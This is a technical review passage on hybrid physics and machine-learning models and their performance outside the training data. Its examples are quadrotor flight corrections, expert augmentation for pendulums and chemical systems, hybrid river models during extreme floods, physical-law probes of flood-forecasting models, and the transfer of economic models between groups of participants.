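Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Control-Friendly Trajectories with Self-Supervised Residual Learning*, tested a learned correction on real flights of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. Their theory combines the equations of a rigid body with those of the drone's controller, but leaves out effects such as air drag. A small network takes the drone's velocity and tilt and adds a correction to its acceleration in each of three directions. They trained the network through the simulation by comparing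 simulated flight paths with recorded ones.

The training and test data came from 16 flight paths, which consisted of four routes flown at different speeds. For the unfamiliar flights, they chose three new routes and flew them more aggressively. The average speed was 2.7 metres per second instead of 1.6, and the average acceleration was 4.4 instead of 2.5 metres per second squared. The root-mean-square errors in predicted position were:

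| Flights | Theory alone | Hybrid | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 9.7 cm | 6.7 cm | 31% |
| Unfamiliar | 11.4 cm | 9.3 cm | 18% |

The correction still helped on the unfamiliar flights, but less than on the test flights. The hybrid's error was 39% higher on the unfamiliar flights than on the test flights, while the theory's was 18% higher. The test flights were probably easy for the network because they shared routes with the training flights, and three unfamiliar flights are a small sample. The comparison did not include a network without a theory, so it does not show whether the theory made the extrapolation safer.

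Guo and colleagues also planned routes along which the correction would be small, so that the theory would be more accurate. With the same controller, this reduced the drone's average distance from its planned path from 11.3 to 9.8 centimetres. Keeping the ordinary route and adding the network to the controller gave an average of 10.4 centimetres. But the new route also doubled the largest jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).

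### Expert augmentation

The quadrotor's physical parameters stay the same from flight to flight, but some hybrids have to estimate the theory's parameters anew for each case. The network that estimates them can fail where the theory and the correction both still hold. Wehenkel, Behrmann and colleagues demonstrated this problem with simulated pendulums in *Robust Hybrid Learning With Expert Augmentation* (2022).

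The theory describes a pendulum without friction and has one parameter, the natural frequency ω₀. An encoder network takes 5 seconds of a pendulum's motion and estimates ω₀ and a description of its friction. The theory and a learned correction then predict the motion up to 20 seconds. The training pendulums had ω₀ between 1.5 and 3.1, and the test pendulums were slower, with ω₀ between 0.5 and 1.5. The theory is equally valid for both groups, but the encoder was not trained on any of the slower pendulums. For small swings, a full swing takes 2π/ω₀ seconds, which is at most 4.2 seconds in the training data. The slowest test pendulum takes 12.6 seconds, so the encoder's 5 seconds of input cover less than half a swing.

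Their remedy, expert augmentation, uses the theory to generate the missing examples:

1. Train the encoder and the correction together in the usual way.
2. Choose, with an expert, a wider range of plausible parameters. For the pendulum they chose 0.5 to 3.5.
3. Take a recorded pendulum, estimate its friction, and replace its ω₀ with a random value from the wider range. Run the theory and the correction to produce an artificial recording whose ω₀ is known.
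4. Freeze the correction, and retrain the encoder on the real and artificial recordings with an added penalty for errors in ω₀.

They applied it to APHYNITY, the method of Yin and colleagues that keeps the correction as small as possible, and to Hybrid-VAE, which estimates a distribution for each parameter instead of a single value. Besides pendulums, they simulated electrical circuits and reacting chemicals. The table gives mean squared errors (geometric means over ten runs) on unfamiliar parameter values:

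| System | APHYNITY | APHYNITY, augmented | Hybrid-VAE | Hybrid-VAE, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.41 | 0.037 | 0.30 | 0.045 |
| Circuit | 0.082 | 0.050 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Chemicals | 2.7 | 0.055 | 2.5 | 0.030 |

For the chemicals, augmentation cut the error by a factor of about 50 to 80. With augmentation, APHYNITY's error was 0.055, the same as its original error on familiar cases. Augmentation helped little on the circuits, because different circuits can produce similar signals and the encoder could not tell their parameters apart.

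The method assumes that the correction stays accurate across the wider range, because any mistake it makes there ends up in the artificial recordings. Wehenkel and colleagues partly tested this assumption by also moving the friction outside its training range. Augmentation still helped, but less as the shift grew. The method suits theories with few parameters, because the random values have to cover the whole range densely. An unnecessarily wide range can also worsen predictions on familiar cases. In these tests the expert's range always included the test conditions, but a user may not be able to ensure this.

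They also used videos of a real double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another. They trained on the last 16 seconds of each recording, when friction had slowed the motion, and tested on the fast first 12 seconds. Augmented APHYNITY predicted better than either the frictionless theory alone or a pure network. However, they chose the range of artificial speeds after plotting the speeds in all the data, including the test data.

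When the equations are complete, a modeller can apply them to each new case. Wei, Ooi and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Neural Physics Solvers*, keep most of a trained network fixed and solve for its last layer so that the output satisfies the governing equations for the new case. This needs no new data. They tested it on a system of reacting chemicals that started from random patterns in training and from geometric shapes in the harder test. Its error rose only from 0.0029 to 0.0046, while the errors of two purely data-driven networks grew by orders of magnitude. The method is not a residual hybrid, and it would not work where the theory lacks a term, because it would force the prediction to obey the wrong equations.

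### Floods larger than any in the training data

Floods are a harder test because nobody knows the full equations of a river catchment. In *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025) trained their models on 531 catchments in the United States, using only years in which the flow stayed below the five-year flood, the level a river exceeds in one year out of five on average. They then tested the models on years with larger floods.

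The theory was HBV, a bucket model with four stores. As in the British river hybrids, an LSTM set the theory's parameters, but only two of them changed from day to day. Over the whole test period, the median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency was 0.75 for the LSTM alone, 0.71 for the hybrid and 0.64 for HBV.

The LSTM also had slightly lower errors on peaks up to the 25-year flood, and the two models were about equal on larger floods. The researchers repeated the training from five random starting points. The hybrid had the lower median error in seven comparisons and the LSTM in three, with four ties. The differences were smaller than the variation between starting points, so they don't show that either model is better. For the largest floods, every model missed the peak by about 60%.

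The hybrid did have one clear advantage. The LSTM computes the flow as a weighted sum of its hidden states hⱼ, which always lie between −1 and 1, so that

flow = b + Σⱼ wⱼhⱼ < b + Σⱼ |wⱼ|

The prediction cannot exceed this limit, however large the storm. In one trained LSTM the limit was 84 millimetres a day and the highest prediction was 79, while some observed floods exceeded 200. In the Pacific Northwest, where the hybrid beat the LSTM on the rarest floods, 7 of the 10 catchments with the highest errors had floods above the limit. Leaving large floods out of the training data lowered the limit, so the problem would be smaller in ordinary use, but some limit would remain.

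HBV's stores can hold any amount of water, and that water has to leave again, so the hybrid has no such limit and produced higher peaks. But HBV has no fast route from rain to river, so it spreads the water from a heavy storm over several slow stores and flattens the peak. This probably explains why the hybrid did worse than the LSTM alone in the dry central states, where short, intense storms run off quickly. The hybrid's LSTM could speed up the response by changing a parameter, but in the largest storms this parameter reached the end of its allowed range. In two of the four extreme events that Acuña Espinoza and colleagues examined closely, the recorded rainfall was less than the river flow. A model that conserves water cannot make up the difference, though melting snow may explain part of it.

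The LSTM's limit could be useful in a residual design, where the LSTM would correct HBV's flow instead of predicting the whole flow. The same formula would then bound the correction, while HBV's flow could still rise with the storm.

### River models under invented weather

Historical records contain few extremes, so *HydroTuring* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tests river models with invented weather. Each of its 37 probes is a controlled experiment that checks whether a model follows a physical law. One probe makes the largest storm up to ten times larger and checks that at least a tenth of the added rain reaches the river.

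A publicly released LSTM for flood forecasting failed 6 of the 11 probes that could be scored from river flow, its only output. In the storm probe, 526 millimetres of rain were added to soil that could hold at most 320, but the LSTM predicted that only 35 millimetres, or 7%, would run off. A simple bucket model that conserves water exactly predicted at least 56%. After two years without rain, the LSTM still predicted a steady flow of 0.3 millimetres a day. Warmer air reduced its predicted flow, as it should, but by less than half as much as in the bucket model. The LSTM passed the probes for simpler behaviour, such as the requirement that a storm must not affect the flow before the rain falls.

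The hybrid dhbv2, which runs HBV with parameters set by a neural network, passed the storm and warming probes but failed six others. When snow fell as rain instead, its total flow changed by 35% of the rain, when the limit was 5%. Adding rain lowered its later flow, and in one run it predicted 10,040 millimetres of river flow when only 8,686 had fallen. The theory kept the response to heavy rain plausible but did not prevent other physical errors.

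Bucket models and other traditional theories were not clearly better overall. They passed 76% of the probes on which Li's group could score them, and the AI-based models, which include dhbv2, passed 74%. The invented catchment is unlike the real ones on which the LSTM trained, so a failure may come from the unfamiliar setting rather than from a general tendency to violate physics. Some results also depend on the values testers choose for missing inputs. In an early test of dhbv2 by Li's group, using a different but reasonable value for one missing attribute changed two verdicts.

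### New people and new questions

Economic models can also lose accuracy when they are fitted to one group of people and applied to another. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, measured this loss for 44 groups of participants from 14 studies. Each participant stated the sure amount of money they valued as much as a gamble. The researchers compared two theories, expected utility and prospect theory, with two flexible learners, a random forest and kernel regression.

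When they trained and tested within the same group, the learners were slightly more accurate for most groups. They then trained each model on one group and tested it on every other. They divided each error by the lowest error that any of the models reached when fitted to the test group itself. A score of 1 means that nothing was lost, and a score of 2 means that the error doubled. The middle 90% of the scores were:

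| Model | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 1.02 | 2.62 |
| Random forest | 1.02 | 6.42 |

At best, the theory and the random forest transferred equally well, but the theory did better in the bad cases, where the random forest's error could exceed six times the lowest achievable error.

A middle 90% of past scores does not cover a new group with a probability of 90%, because the new group adds transfers that nobody has observed. With n groups, of which r serve for training each time, the guaranteed coverage is

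2 × 0.95 × (n − r) / (n + 1) − 1

With n = 44 and r = 1, this is about 81%. The guarantee assumes that the new group comes from the same population of groups as the old ones. It would not cover, for example, a model fitted to students and applied to bankers if no earlier group resembled bankers.

Andrews and colleagues also examined why the learners transferred badly. When they kept only groups that had answered the same questions, all four methods had nearly identical intervals. The learners therefore predicted about as well as the theories for new people, and did worse mainly when the gambles changed. This is consistent with the fact that trees extrapolate poorly, whereas prospect theory extends its curve to larger prizes.

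None of the four methods is a hybrid, so the study does not show how a correction to prospect theory would transfer. The same data could settle this if a researcher fitted a hybrid to one group, tested it on groups that answered other questions, and compared its worst errors with those of prospect theory alone.
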